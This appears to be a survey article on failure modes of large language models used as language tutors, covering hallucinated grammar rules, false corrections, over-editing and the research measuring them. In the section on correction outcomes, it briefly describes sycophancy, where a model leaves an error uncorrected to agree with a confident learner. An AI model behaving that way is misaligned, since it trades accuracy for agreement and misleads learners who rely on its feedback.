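# Failure modes of large language models used as language tutors

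## What a language tutor does and what counts as an error

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing with plausible next words. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all run on such models. People learning another language (an L2, as opposed to the L1 they grew up with) use these programs as tutors. They paste in a paragraph and ask what is wrong with it, ask why a verb takes one form and not another, or rehearse a conversation with a landlord. The help costs little and is available at any hour. It also fails in ways that are hard for learners to notice, because they don't yet have the knowledge needed to spot the mistakes. A tutor may state a false grammar rule, correct a sentence that was fine, miss a mistake, or leave the learner unable to manage without it. To judge these failures, readers need some background on what tutors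 do, whether correction works, and what makes a sentence wrong.

### Four jobs and their users

A tutor corrects, explains, converses and sets exercises. People may ask a chatbot for all of these in one sitting, but they require different skills. Correcting means turning a faulty sentence into an acceptable one, which computer scientists have worked on for decades as grammatical error correction. Explaining means saying something true about the language, such as which rule the sentence broke. This is called a metalinguistic explanation. A competent native speaker can correct by ear, but many native speakers cannot give such explanations at all. In conversation, the tutor must repeatedly decide whether a mistake is worth interrupting for. An exercise needs an answer key, and a mistake in the key reaches everyone who does the exercise.

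Success at one job is therefore weak evidence of success at another. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models twenty English sentences built from errors in biotechnical science students' homework, and asked the models to correct and explain each one. They judged the surface corrections impressive but found that the explanations often lacked the knowledge of terminology and subject matter that teaching requires. The test was small, but the gap between correction and explanation is what one would expect.

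It is hard to say exactly how many people use models as language tutors. The closest figure comes from Microsoft. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025 into thirty topics, and "Language learning and translation" ranked fourth, behind technology, work and health. The ranking doesn't show what share of conversations the topic made up, and the category includes both students of Japanese and tourists who want a menu translated. The topic fell during the summer months, as science did, which hints that a good part of it is study. The sample excludes anyone signed in through a school's or employer's account.

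Other figures cover teaching in all subjects. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. Their classifier found the assistant actively teaching in 67% of the conversations it could assess, but only 15% of the teaching conversations concerned academic coursework. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that people test what they know in up to 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week. Much language correction probably also happens outside lessons, as when someone who wants a better job application in an L2 receives corrections without necessarily wanting to learn from them. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about two thirds of writing requests in June 2025 asked ChatGPT to work on existing text, for example by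 editing, critiquing or translating it.

Language apps also offer conversation practice with AI. Duolingo had 64.9 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, counting everyone who opened the app, which was 29% more than a year before, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). Its AI conversation feature, Video Call, is available to most new subscribers to one paid tier, according to Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo daily active users reach 58.7 million* (2026). Smaller products sell conversation practice as their main service, and *AI Conversational Tutors in Foreign Language Learning* (2025) examines four of them: Talkio, TalkPal, Univerbal and Langua. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) call second-language (L2) education one of the most common uses of AI and one of the least evaluated.

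### From closed lists to open answers

*Position* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces four generations of language-teaching software: handcrafted rules from the 1960s to the 1990s, then statistical systems, then neural networks such as those in Grammarly and Duolingo, and large language models in the 2020s. The contrast between the oldest and newest generations matters most for the question of errors.

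Rule-based systems such as the University of Illinois's PLATO ran drills with few possible answers. More ambitious programs added a parser, software that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and a list of anticipated mistakes. Suppose the exercise is to put *She goes to Lyon* into the past. The programmer writes a rule for the right answer, *She went to Lyon*, and more rules for common wrong answers, such as *She goed to Lyon*, each with a ready-made comment. When a learner types *goed*, the program shows the comment for that mistake. A person wrote the comment and could check it once, because the program shows the same text every time.

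The drawback of these systems was limited coverage. They gave a generic comment or none on mistakes that nobody had foreseen, and they could mark an unforeseen good answer wrong. Ye and colleagues note that they struggled once an exchange became complex or depended on context. Researchers call language an ill-defined domain because learners' sentences vary too much for anyone to list them in advance.

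A large language model has no list of answers that somebody has checked. It builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely continuation, so the same question can get different answers. Šekrst and Kovačić stress that the model has no internal check that separates true statements from merely probable ones, and that the same process produces false and correct explanations in the same confident prose. Developers can attach a grammar reference for the model to search, or let it work through a problem before it replies. These additions can change how often the answer is right, but nobody has checked the answer in advance.

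Shao and colleagues reprint a short exchange in which a model answers questions that a drill program could not, but leads the learner away from a correct guess. The exchange comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that began in 2023, so the model is probably an old one. The user asks how to say "I'm hungry" in Thai and gets a usable phrase. The user had thought it was *hiu khao*, literally "hungry for rice", and the model says that this is common too. The user then asks whether *hiu* with the word for water means "thirsty". The model replies that *hiu* specifically means "hungry" and offers *kàat náam* instead. But the everyday Thai for being thirsty is *hiu nam*, as the learner guessed, while *kàat náam* suggests dehydration.

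### Kinds of corrective feedback

Corrective feedback is any response that tells or shows learners that something they produced was wrong. Suppose a French speaker writes *She has gone to Lyon yesterday*, on the pattern of *elle est allée*. Standard English wants *went*, because *yesterday* names a finished time. A tutor could answer in any of these ways:

- **Recast:** "Oh, she went to Lyon yesterday? What did she do there?" The tutor repeats the sentence in correct form without saying what changed.
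- **Prompt:** "She … to Lyon yesterday?" or "Try the verb again." The tutor withholds the answer so that the learner has to find it.
- **Metalinguistic explanation:** "*Yesterday* is a finished time, and English doesn't use the present perfect with a finished time."

Teachers combine these freely. One can state the reason and leave the repair to the learner, or supply both at once.

*Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (Lyster and Ranta, 1997) is the most influential description of how teachers correct errors and how learners respond. It analyzed about eighteen hours of teaching in four French immersion classrooms in Canada. Recasts, in which the teacher restates what the learner said without the error, made up 55% of the feedback. Learners responded to the correction after only 31% of recasts and repaired the error after only 18%. When teachers asked directly for the missing form, learners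 always responded, and they repaired the error 46% of the time. Learners can easily mistake a recast for ordinary conversation, particularly when a question follows it.

An immediate repair is poor evidence of learning because the learner may be echoing the correction. Šekrst and Kovačić cite recent work on this difficulty and a much older point by Pit Corder, a founder of the study of learner errors, that learners can produce a correct form by imitation without having formed a rule. They also report that language models, by default, typically reformulate the sentence at once, often without prompting the learner or giving a reason. This removes the step in which learners search their own knowledge.

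### Does correction help?

Most of the pooled evidence suggests that correcting learners' errors helps them. Shaofeng Li (2010) meta-analysed 33 studies and found a medium effect of around 0.6 standard deviations, enough to lift an average learner above nearly three quarters of an uncorrected group. The effect held up over time and was larger in laboratories than in classrooms. Lyster and Kazuya Saito (2010) pooled 15 classroom studies covering 827 learners and also found lasting gains, which were larger for prompts than for recasts. For writing, EunYoung Kang and Zhaohong Han (2015) pooled 21 studies and found a benefit of roughly half a standard deviation, which varied with the learners' proficiency, the setting and the kind of text.

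John Truscott has long argued the opposite. *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes* (1996) urged teachers to stop correcting grammar. Truscott held that existing studies showed no lasting gain, and that none was likely because grammar develops gradually and in its own order, which written corrections hardly affect. Truscott also argued that correction does harm, because it takes up time and teaches students to avoid errors by writing short, simple sentences. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Truscott's best estimate was that correction makes students' writing slightly less accurate, and the paper concluded that any real benefit must be very small.

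Part of the dispute is over what to measure. In many of the favorable studies, researchers correct one or two structures, often English articles, and then test those same structures. Truscott wants to see improvement in free writing, where the learner is thinking about content. Catherine van Beuningen and colleagues (2012) largely met that demand. They corrected errors of every kind in the Dutch writing of 268 secondary school pupils and found better accuracy in new texts, without the predicted shift to simpler language. Their results make the strong claim that correction does nothing for writing look wrong, though Truscott's warning about narrow tests still applies to much of the literature.

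Evidence on feedback from language models is more limited. Edgell and colleagues point to a trial by Meyer and colleagues (2024), in which 459 learners of English wrote essays and some received comments from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old. Those who got comments revised 0.19 standard deviations better than those who got none. However, they were tested on revising the same essay with the comments at hand, which is much easier than writing a new one unaided.

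If a good correction changes what a learner believes about the language, a bad one can too. But if Truscott is right that correction does little to a learner's grammar, a bad correction mostly wastes the learner's time and lowers their confidence.

### The target norm

A tutor judges whether a learner's sentence is wrong against a target norm, which is a particular variety and standard of the language. Some sentences are wrong under any norm, such as *She Lyon to went*, which no variety of English allows. Such clear violations make up less of a tutor's work than one might think. An examiner in Britain or the United States would mark *She has gone to Lyon yesterday* wrong, but linguists have recorded the present perfect with words like *yesterday* in spoken Indian and Australian English.

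A sentence can be grammatical and still be wrong in register, the fit between wording and occasion. Five of the twenty sentences that Šekrst and Kovačić used had no grammatical errors, but their wording was wrong for the field, in the way that *heart and blood vessel diseases* is wrong where a specialist writes *cardiovascular diseases*. The models detected 21% of the terminology problems with a general prompt and 89% when the prompt gave the discipline, topic and expected register. They had missed most of these problems because the general prompt didn't state the norm, rather than because they lacked the ability to detect them.

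Whether a sentence counts as an error can depend on the region. Many Americans would see a slip in *The team are playing well*, which is ordinary in Britain. *Did you eat yet?* is ordinary in the United States but sounds foreign to many Britons. A learner of Spanish who addresses friends as *ustedes* is following Latin American usage, which differs from that of most of Spain. Edgell and colleagues chose UK/US English as the target for L2-Bench, their set of test tasks, partly because English is the most-studied L2 in 79% of countries. Stating a target is an improvement on what most users do when they ask a chatbot to fix a paragraph, but this target still combines two standards that disagree on sentences like *The team are playing well*.

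Language authorities sometimes disagree or change their guidance. In 2010 the Royal Spanish Academy advised writers to drop the accent from *sólo* ("only"), even where the word could be confused with *solo* ("alone"). Many writers kept it, and in 2023 the Academy reworded its guidance to let writers use the accent where they see a risk of ambiguity. A tutor who tells a learner that *sólo* is simply a spelling mistake presents a disputed rule as settled.

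Once the norm is settled, a tutor must still decide how much of the sentence to change. A minimal edit corrects the errors and otherwise keeps the learner's wording. A fluency edit also rewrites acceptable wording to make it sound better. Replacing *has gone* with *went* is a minimal edit, while rewriting the sentence as *She took a trip to Lyon yesterday* is a fluency edit. Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction*, acknowledge that there is no sharp line between the two, but they prefer minimal edits for learners. They draw on guidelines that instruct annotators, who correct learner texts for research, to help learners say what they were trying to say. Telling learners to say something else may discourage them, and it teaches them to avoid the error instead of correcting it.

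### How far people agree

Given the same learner text, people do not make the same corrections. Christopher Bryant and Hwee Tou Ng (2015) gathered corrections of 50 student essays from ten annotators, and then scored the annotators against one another as if each were a machine. The score, F0.5, combines precision P (the share of a corrector's changes that the reference corrections also contain) with recall R (the share of the reference changes that the corrector made):

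F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight because a false correction is considered worse than a missed error. No human annotator scored above 75%, even when the other annotators' corrections served as the reference. This is partly because most faulty sentences can be corrected in several good ways, which is harmless, but people also disagree about whether a sentence contains an error. Joel Tetreault and Martin Chodorow (2008) showed that relying on a single rater can distort the measured accuracy of a program that detects errors in English prepositions.

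Teachers and annotators also make mistakes. Icy Lee (2004) had secondary school teachers in Hong Kong correct a student essay, and only about half of their corrections were accurate. Davis and colleagues describe two earlier evaluations, each on samples of 100 sentences, in which models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era caught errors left uncorrected in the human reference. Šekrst and Kovačić's raters agreed on more than 90% of judgments before any discussion, but they were comparing the models' output with a reference correction, which is simpler than marking a text without one.

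A model that departs from one teacher's answer key has not necessarily made a mistake. It is fairer to compare the model with several competent teachers and to group the sentences on which they disagree separately.

### Four outcomes of a correction decision

Disputed cases aside, any decision about a piece of learner language has one of four outcomes once the target norm is fixed.

| | Tutor flags it | Tutor does not flag it |
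|---|---|---|
| **Error under the target norm** | Right correction, if the repair is also good | Missed error |
| **Acceptable under the target norm** | False correction | Rightly left alone |

How much a learner can trust a flag depends on how often the learner makes errors, as well as on the tutor's accuracy. Suppose a tutor flags 90% of faulty sentences and 10% of acceptable ones. A beginner who writes 100 sentences, 60 of them faulty, gets 54 correct flags and 4 false ones. An advanced learner with 10 faulty sentences in 100 gets 9 correct flags and 9 false ones, so half of the flags are wrong.

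A model may leave an error uncorrected because it fails to detect it, or because it goes along with a learner who seems sure of the sentence. The second case is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

The table also leaves out the tutor's explanation of the change, which can be false even when the correction is right. Suppose the tutor correctly replaces *has gone* with *went* but adds that English uses the present perfect only for actions that are still going on. *I have read that book twice* is ordinary English even though the reading is over, and a learner who believes the rule will start to "correct" sentences like it.

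## False grammar rules and explanations

AI researchers call fluent output with no basis in fact a hallucination, and the false rule about the present perfect is an example. A hallucinated rule is a general statement about a language that is false by the standard being taught and fails on the kinds of ordinary sentences the learner will soon meet.

The last part of the definition matters because a lot of good teaching is also false, strictly speaking. Beginners' textbooks often tell learners to use *some* in positive statements and *any* in questions and negatives. *Would you like some tea?* and *Any bus will get you there* both break that rule. Still, the rule works for most sentences that a beginner writes, and teachers know where it fails and add the exceptions later. The difference between a simplification and a hallucination is a matter of degree, and depends on how often the rule misleads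 learners and whether anyone will correct it later.

### Checked examples

Song, Krishna and colleagues (2024) had teachers check GPT-4's explanations of German and Chinese grammar corrections, and checked the English ones themselves. Their paper, *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models*, includes many of the mistakes they found. In one English explanation, GPT-4 hallucinated a rule that *best* is for comparing several items and *most* is for cases without a comparison. The rule is false, because *most* is also used in comparisons, as in *the most expensive of the three*.

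A model can also explain a correction with a real grammar rule that doesn't apply to the sentence. A learner of German wrote *dass integrationsprozes entwickelt sich schneller* ("that integration process develops faster"). The corrected version, *dass ein Integrationsprozess sich schneller entwickelt*, put the verb at the end. GPT-4's explanation was that German verbs come after the subject. That describes many main clauses, but in a clause that begins with *dass* the verb goes last. The learner's sentence already followed the stated rule, with the verb directly after the subject.

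In another example, the correction was right but GPT-4's explanation was wrong. The corrected text had *jedem Menschen* ("each person"), and GPT-4 explained *Menschen* as a plural that agrees with *jedem*. But *jedem* takes a singular noun, and *Mensch* belongs to a group of nouns that add *-en* in the dative singular. A learner who believes the explanation may write *jedem Kindern* for "each child" instead of *jedem Kind*.

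These faults can overlap. GPT-4 explained the ending in *mit 2 Zimmern* ("with two rooms") by saying that German uses the dative to indicate the number of rooms. The ending is right, but the dative is needed because the preposition *mit* always takes it. The rule GPT-4 gave is a hallucination, since *Die Wohnung hat zwei Zimmer* ("the flat has two rooms") also gives the number of rooms but has no dative.

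### Using a grammar and describing it

Five-year-olds form regular English plurals without knowing what a noun is. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses this example to distinguish the mostly implicit knowledge people use to speak from metalanguage, which is language about language. People learn metalanguage separately, often at school.

Something similar probably holds for language models. A model learns to write *mit zwei Zimmern* from a huge number of German sentences, almost none of which mention the dative, but it learns to explain the dative from a much smaller body of textbooks, websites and forum answers, some of them wrong. When a learner asks why a form was corrected, the model generates a plausible explanation, which may not match whatever produced the correct form.

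Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested how closely the two kinds of knowledge are connected. A model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can find out which of two sentences it favors without asking it a question. The team used 1,048 pairs of English sentences that differ in one small feature, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. For sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct preference is

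ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

A positive value means the model is more likely to write S₁. The team then asked the models directly, with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and measured how strongly each model favored one answer. They used eight wordings and averaged over the two sentence orders when a question showed both sentences.

They ran both tests on 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both tests usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

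Weak agreement alone doesn't show that a model lacks access to its own knowledge, so Song, Mahowald and Hu added a stricter test. If a model has this access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model. The team compared OLMo models that differ only in the random numbers that training started from. The models' answers predicted a near-identical model's probabilities about as well as their own. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. The team concludes that the models' stated knowledge of grammar is real but distinct from the knowledge they use to write.

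The experiment is limited as evidence about tutors because it tested judgments rather than explanations, and only in English. The authors also acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. Models with 70 billion parameters or more were more accurate when asked than when measured by probability, so asking can still be useful. But if a model's answers about grammar don't come from the knowledge it uses to write, a tutor's flawless German is poor evidence that its explanations of German grammar are correct.

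Learners also ask questions that rest on a mistake, such as the belief that English has a tense it lacks. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4. They made up five names for grammatical constructions, including the "Reverted Focus construction" and the "Pristine Exemplar construction". Each prompt gave GPT-4 one of these names, an example sentence and six more sentences, and asked for the three that showed the same construction. All the sentences in a prompt were of one familiar type, such as the passive, so there was no real distinction for GPT-4 to find.

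In Dunn and Eida's study, GPT-4 declined only a handful of some 2,500 prompts. One of those replies concerned a construction that Dunn and Eida had invented, yet GPT-4 supplied a definition for it. It said it had failed to find a possessive pronoun as the subject of a subordinate clause after a verb like *knew*, and added further conditions that Dunn and Eida call partly nonsensical.

They also report that GPT-4 sorted the sentences consistently, with 90% to 95% agreement across different names and examples, and they infer that the model has grammatical categories that people do not recognize. That inference is shakier. Each invented name and sentence type had 100 prompts, each with six sentences drawn at random from a pool of 100. About three quarters of all possible pairs of sentences therefore never appeared together under a given name, and most of the rest did so only once, which is too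 few times to reveal inconsistency. In a second test, on the small open model Pythia 1.4B, they used an algorithm to split each set of sentences into two groups based on the model's internal representations, then trained a classifier on the same representations to recover the groups. The classifier did so almost perfectly, but that result was close to guaranteed because the groups had been derived from those representations.

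The most important finding for tutoring is that GPT-4 accepted a nonexistent piece of grammar and used it. The prompt did put pressure on the model to produce three sentences, but a learner's mistaken question puts the same kind of pressure on it to answer.

### How often explanations are right

#### German and Chinese

In an early study, Song and colleagues asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 to explain each change between thirty sentences written by learners of German and their corrected versions. They gave it one worked example. Of the 90 changes, GPT-4 identified 60.2% and correctly explained only 40.6%.

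Much of the difficulty was in identifying the separate changes within a correction. When the researchers listed the changes in the prompt, 82% received a suitable explanation. They therefore built a system in which one model splits the correction into its smallest meaningful changes and GPT-4 then explains each one, guided by several examples. Two German teachers accepted 93.9% of 1,986 explanations from this system, and two Chinese teachers accepted 96.4% of 523. The researchers judged about 200 English explanations themselves and accepted 92.2%.

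Most of the faulty explanations in the German study misdescribed the change but gave the right reason for it. Only 29, or 1.5% of all explanations, gave a wrong reason. However, the teachers were told to let imprecise explanations pass, and the system left some changes unexplained. When those unexplained changes are counted, the share with an accepted explanation falls to about 90% of the 2,082 changes the system found. The corrections also came from existing collections of corrected learner texts, whereas a chatbot has to explain its own corrections, including the bad ones.

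*EXCGEC* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of GPT-4, in Chinese. GPT-4 was again given a list of the changes, and it explained the corrections in 10,000 samples. Twelve postgraduates in Chinese linguistics screened the results, with at least two checking each sample, and kept 8,216. Each sample contains two corrections on average. If one bad explanation was enough to get a sample rejected and failures were independent, about 91% of the individual explanations were acceptable, somewhat below the teachers' figure.

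The same paper tests whether open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, do better when they correct an error before explaining it or after. Qwen1.5-7B-chat scored 26.5 out of 100 on correction (F0.5) when it corrected first and 13.7 when it explained first. Its accuracy in naming the type of error fell from 62% to 23%. When given correct explanations, it scored 66 on correction, so its own faulty explanations were apparently misleading it. These models are small and old, and a current model that reasons before answering may not have this weakness.

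#### Estonian

Few explained corrections of Estonian have been published for a model to learn from. *Paragraph-level Error Correction and Explanation Generation* (Vainikko, Kamarik et al., 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could explain the corrections to 40 sentences by learners of Estonian. Annotators with linguistic training rated each explanation good, fair or poor, and good and fair ones counted as accurate. When the prompt contained several examples and the original and corrected sentences, 65% of the long explanations were accurate. When it also listed each change and its error type, 91% were.

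Short explanations did worse, at 52%, usually because they restated the correction without giving a reason. In an earlier round without examples, asking for the long explanation before the short one raised the accuracy of the long explanations from 62.5% to 83%.

The team then trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Estonian model to correct, classify and explain errors without GPT-4o. This system had to explain its own corrections, as a chatbot does. Of its long explanations, 63.5% were good or fair at the lower of two temperature settings, and 37% were at the higher.

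Many of the faults were in the terminology. The system misused or made up a grammatical term in 24% of the long explanations but only 3% of the short ones, mostly because the short ones contain fewer terms. In one example, the system correctly changed a form to *terrassil* ("on the terrace") but called it the inessive case instead of the adessive. A learner who looks up the inessive will find forms that end in *-s* and mean "inside".

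#### Arabic

In *Evaluating large language models' Arabic grammar error corrections and explanations* (Mohi et al., 2026), four expert native speakers of Arabic rated corrections and explanations for Modern Standard Arabic on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Model | Grammatical correctness of the corrected sentence | Accuracy of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| ALLaM, with examples in the prompt | 2.64 | 1.48 |
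| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 2.40 | 2.08 |
| Gemini, fine-tuned | 1.76 | 2.26 |

ALLaM, a model that Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority built for Arabic, corrected about as well as GPT-4o but explained far worse. Gemini showed the opposite pattern. These results are good evidence that a model can be good at correcting and bad at explaining, or the reverse, but weaker evidence of how the models compare. Three of the models were fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task) on about 300 corrections with explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. ALLaM saw only a couple of examples in its prompt, which may account for much of its poor performance. The raters also agreed only modestly, with kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29, so small differences in the table mean little.

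#### School English

Models now correct common English errors almost without fail, so one would expect their best explanations to be in English. For *FEANEL*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 essays, half from pupils aged 9 to 11 and half from secondary-level learners in China. Experienced English teachers corrected the essays, sorted more than 8,600 errors into 29 types and wrote an explanation for each error. The researchers then gave models the essays and corrections and asked them to classify and explain the errors.

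Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the names of the error types, matched the teachers' label for 72% of the errors in the younger pupils' essays and 76% in the older pupils'. GPT-4o matched 62% and 67%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B matched 35% and 40%. Teachers who had not worked on the dataset scored 80% and 77% on a subset, so by early 2025 the best model was close to a second teacher on the older pupils' writing. Explaining an error takes more than labelling it correctly, but a tutor that mistakes a tense error for an agreement error will nearly always give the wrong reason.

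*FEANEL* is less informative about the explanations themselves, because it scores them by how many words they share with a teacher's version. Two correct explanations may share few words, and replacing "inessive" with "adessive" makes a true explanation false but barely changes its score. On one such measure, the outside teachers scored only 34 out of 100 for the younger pupils' essays, and the best model scored 29.

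Newer models have not removed the problem, to judge by the small 2026 test by Šekrst and Kovačić.

#### Across the world's languages

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models know about the grammar of languages in general. Its multiple-choice questions came from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database that linguists compiled from published descriptions. The database covers 192 features, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns, and 2,660 languages, but it has many gaps.

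GPT-4o did best of the models tested, but it answered only 36.7% of the questions correctly, no better than always choosing the most common answer to each question. Accuracy was higher for languages with more available material, and the size of a language's Wikipedia was among the better predictors. Accuracy was highest on questions about vocabulary and among the lowest on questions about sound systems.

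GPT-4o's error rate of two in three is an average across 2,660 languages, most of which have few learners, and a student of Spanish will probably see fewer errors. A learner of a language with little online text is likely to get worse explanations and to have fewer grammars and forums to check them against. Arčon and colleagues also review a 2025 test of grammar for teaching Chinese as a second language, in which models recognized simple grammar points well but did much worse as the tasks became more complex. Even in a language with abundant text, a model that answers beginners' questions well may answer harder ones badly.

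### The language of the question

A beginner usually has to ask about an L2 in their L1, and this can change the answer. Schneider and Anastasopoulos describe an experiment by Behzad and colleagues (2024) with sentences in English, German, Russian, Ukrainian and Korean. The researchers asked models to tell learners' ungrammatical sentences from the corrected versions. They varied the language of the question separately from that of the sentences, and the models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. A model that handles questions about German well when asked in English may therefore handle the same questions less well when asked in Korean.

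Vainikko and colleagues found that Estonian prompts produced more precise and more fluent explanations of Estonian corrections than English prompts did. If this holds for other languages, beginners would get the best explanations in a language they cannot yet read. The evidence is too limited for a general rule about which language to use, because Behzad and colleagues tested judgments rather than explanations, and the Estonian comparison was an early step in choosing a prompt. Still, an accuracy figure from English prompts may not apply to a learner who asks in Ukrainian.

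### What false explanations do to learners

False explanations can harm learners only if learners use explanations, and there is some evidence that they do. Rod Ellis, Shawn Loewen and Rosemary Erlam (2006) had 34 learners of English do speaking tasks that called for the past tense. When learners made errors, one group received recasts, another received short metalinguistic explanations, and a third received no correction. In tests about two weeks later, the group that received explanations did best. The study was small and used only correct explanations, but learners who rely on explanations have no obvious way to recognize false ones.

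Michael Tomasello and Carol Herron (1988) came close to testing the effect of an overly broad rule in a classroom experiment. They taught French to English speakers and let some students generalize from regular examples until they got an exception wrong, then the teacher corrected them. Other students were simply taught the exception as an exception. The first group learned the exceptions better. Learners therefore do extend a rule to sentences where it fails, and the error can help them if it is corrected at once. A tutor that states a hallucinated rule misleads learners in a similar way, but they may never be corrected.

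The harm may also have limits. Peter Green and Karlheinz Hecht (1992) asked 300 German learners of English to correct faulty sentences and state the rules involved. The learners corrected 78% of the errors but gave a valid rule for only 46%. People can evidently write correct sentences even when they don't know the rule or believe a false one, because much of their language use doesn't depend on rules they can state. A false rule should matter most when learners consciously apply it, as beginners often do and as more advanced learners do when they proofread an essay or take a grammar test. A learner who believes that *most* is never used to compare things might then change a correct sentence into a wrong one.

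Learners who write more meet more false explanations. The secondary-level essays in *FEANEL* contain about 11 errors each. If a tutor explains every correction and gives a wrong reason 1.5% of the time, as GPT-4 did in the German two-step system, about 15% of essays will come back with at least one false reason, assuming the mistakes are independent. At that rate, a learner who submits an essay every week would meet several false reasons in a year. Including every kind of fault that the German teachers marked raises the share of affected essays to about half. These estimates assume that the corrections are right and that the tutor receives a list of the changes, so an ordinary chatbot could do worse.

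Learners will find many of these false explanations hard to notice. In arithmetic, a false method often produces a wrong number that a student can check, but the false reason for *Zimmern* accompanies the correct form, which makes the reason look reliable. A learner could catch the mistake about the German verb by seeing that the stated rule fits the original sentence better than the corrected one, but that requires closely reading a sentence the tutor has just marked wrong.

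Learners' own ratings are a weak check on the quality of explanations. Vainikko and colleagues had six learners and five teachers try the Estonian system on real texts, and both groups found about 70% of the long explanations at least somewhat useful. A learner may well find an explanation useful even when it names the wrong grammatical case, because the learner is still learning to tell the cases apart.

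## Correcting what was not wrong

A false correction is a change that a tutor presents as a correction even though the learner's wording was acceptable under the target norm. A tutor that leaves a sentence alone but mentions that a native speaker might phrase it differently has made a suggestion instead, which may well be useful.

### What a false correction can change

In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) discuss an example from BEA-2019, a standard test set made up mostly of English learners' writing. The learner wrote *when the semester start* and then *students can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling*. The one clear error is *start* for *starts*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, fixed it but also changed *can not* to *can't*, *beach* to *the beach* and *travelling*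 to *traveling*.

The last of these changes is the simplest kind of false correction, in which a tutor treats an acceptable form as an error. British writers spell *travelling* with two *l*s.

A tutor can also polish the style without saying so. If it returns *students find it hard to resist the lure of sun, sand and travel* as the "corrected" version, the learner can't tell which changes fix errors and which only improve the style.

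The most serious kind of unnecessary correction changes what the learner meant. The corrected sentence *Students can't get away to enjoy the sunshine* is good English, but it describes students stuck at university, when the learner apparently meant that they were still thinking about the beach.

A tutor can also be overconfident about any of these changes, stating it with more certainty than the tutor's reliability warrants. "Americans write *traveling*" and "The correct spelling is *traveling*" may lead to the same edit, but the second implies that the original was wrong. If only half of a tutor's changes are needed and it states every one as fact, it is overconfident even about the ones that are right.

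### Why models over-edit

Models correct phrases that were not wrong partly because of their training. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, point out that models first learn to predict the next token, and that later training to follow instructions gives them more freedom in wording their answers. Both stages encourage fluent text. Learners often write phrases that are grammatical but unusual, and a model that writes out the whole corrected sentence has to copy those phrases exactly, even though its training favors more common ones. Some older correction programs avoided this problem because they labeled each word with an edit from a fixed list and could not rephrase a clause.

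In two early evaluations that Davis and colleagues describe, human raters preferred the output of GPT models because it was more fluent. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, so this preference may well add to the tendency to rewrite, though neither evaluation tested that.

The instruction also matters, because "Correct my English" doesn't tell the model whether an informal word or an odd but understandable phrase counts as an error. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, argue that a request for minimal edits has the same problem, since the model still has to decide what an error is. According to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), models given no limits on editing routinely mix necessary corrections with matters of taste.

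### Precision and recall

Researchers measure over-editing with precision, recall and F0.5, the scores that Bryant and Ng used to compare human annotators. An edit that matches one of a human corrector's is a true positive (TP). An edit without a match is a false positive (FP), and an error that only the human corrected is a false negative (FN). Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so it falls with every needless edit. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), so it falls with every missed error. In terms of these counts,

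F0.5 = 1.25 × TP / (1.25 × TP + FP + 0.25 × FN)

A needless edit therefore adds four times as much to the denominator as a missed error does. The effect is large. Suppose two tutors correct a text with 20 errors:

| | Right edits | Needless edits | Missed errors | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tutor A** | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| **Tutor B** | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

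Tutors A and B would score almost the same, about 0.62, on a measure that weights precision and recall equally. Tutor B scores far higher on F0.5, which gives precision more weight. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes large language models as resembling Tutor A and small models trained specifically for correction as resembling Tutor B.

This weighting is based on the idea that a false correction is worse than a missed error, which is plausible for learners. A missed error leaves them no worse informed, whereas a false correction can replace something they knew with something false. But the factor of four is a convention and isn't based on measurements of what learners lose. Someone checking a job application might reasonably prefer Tutor A and ignore the changes they don't like.

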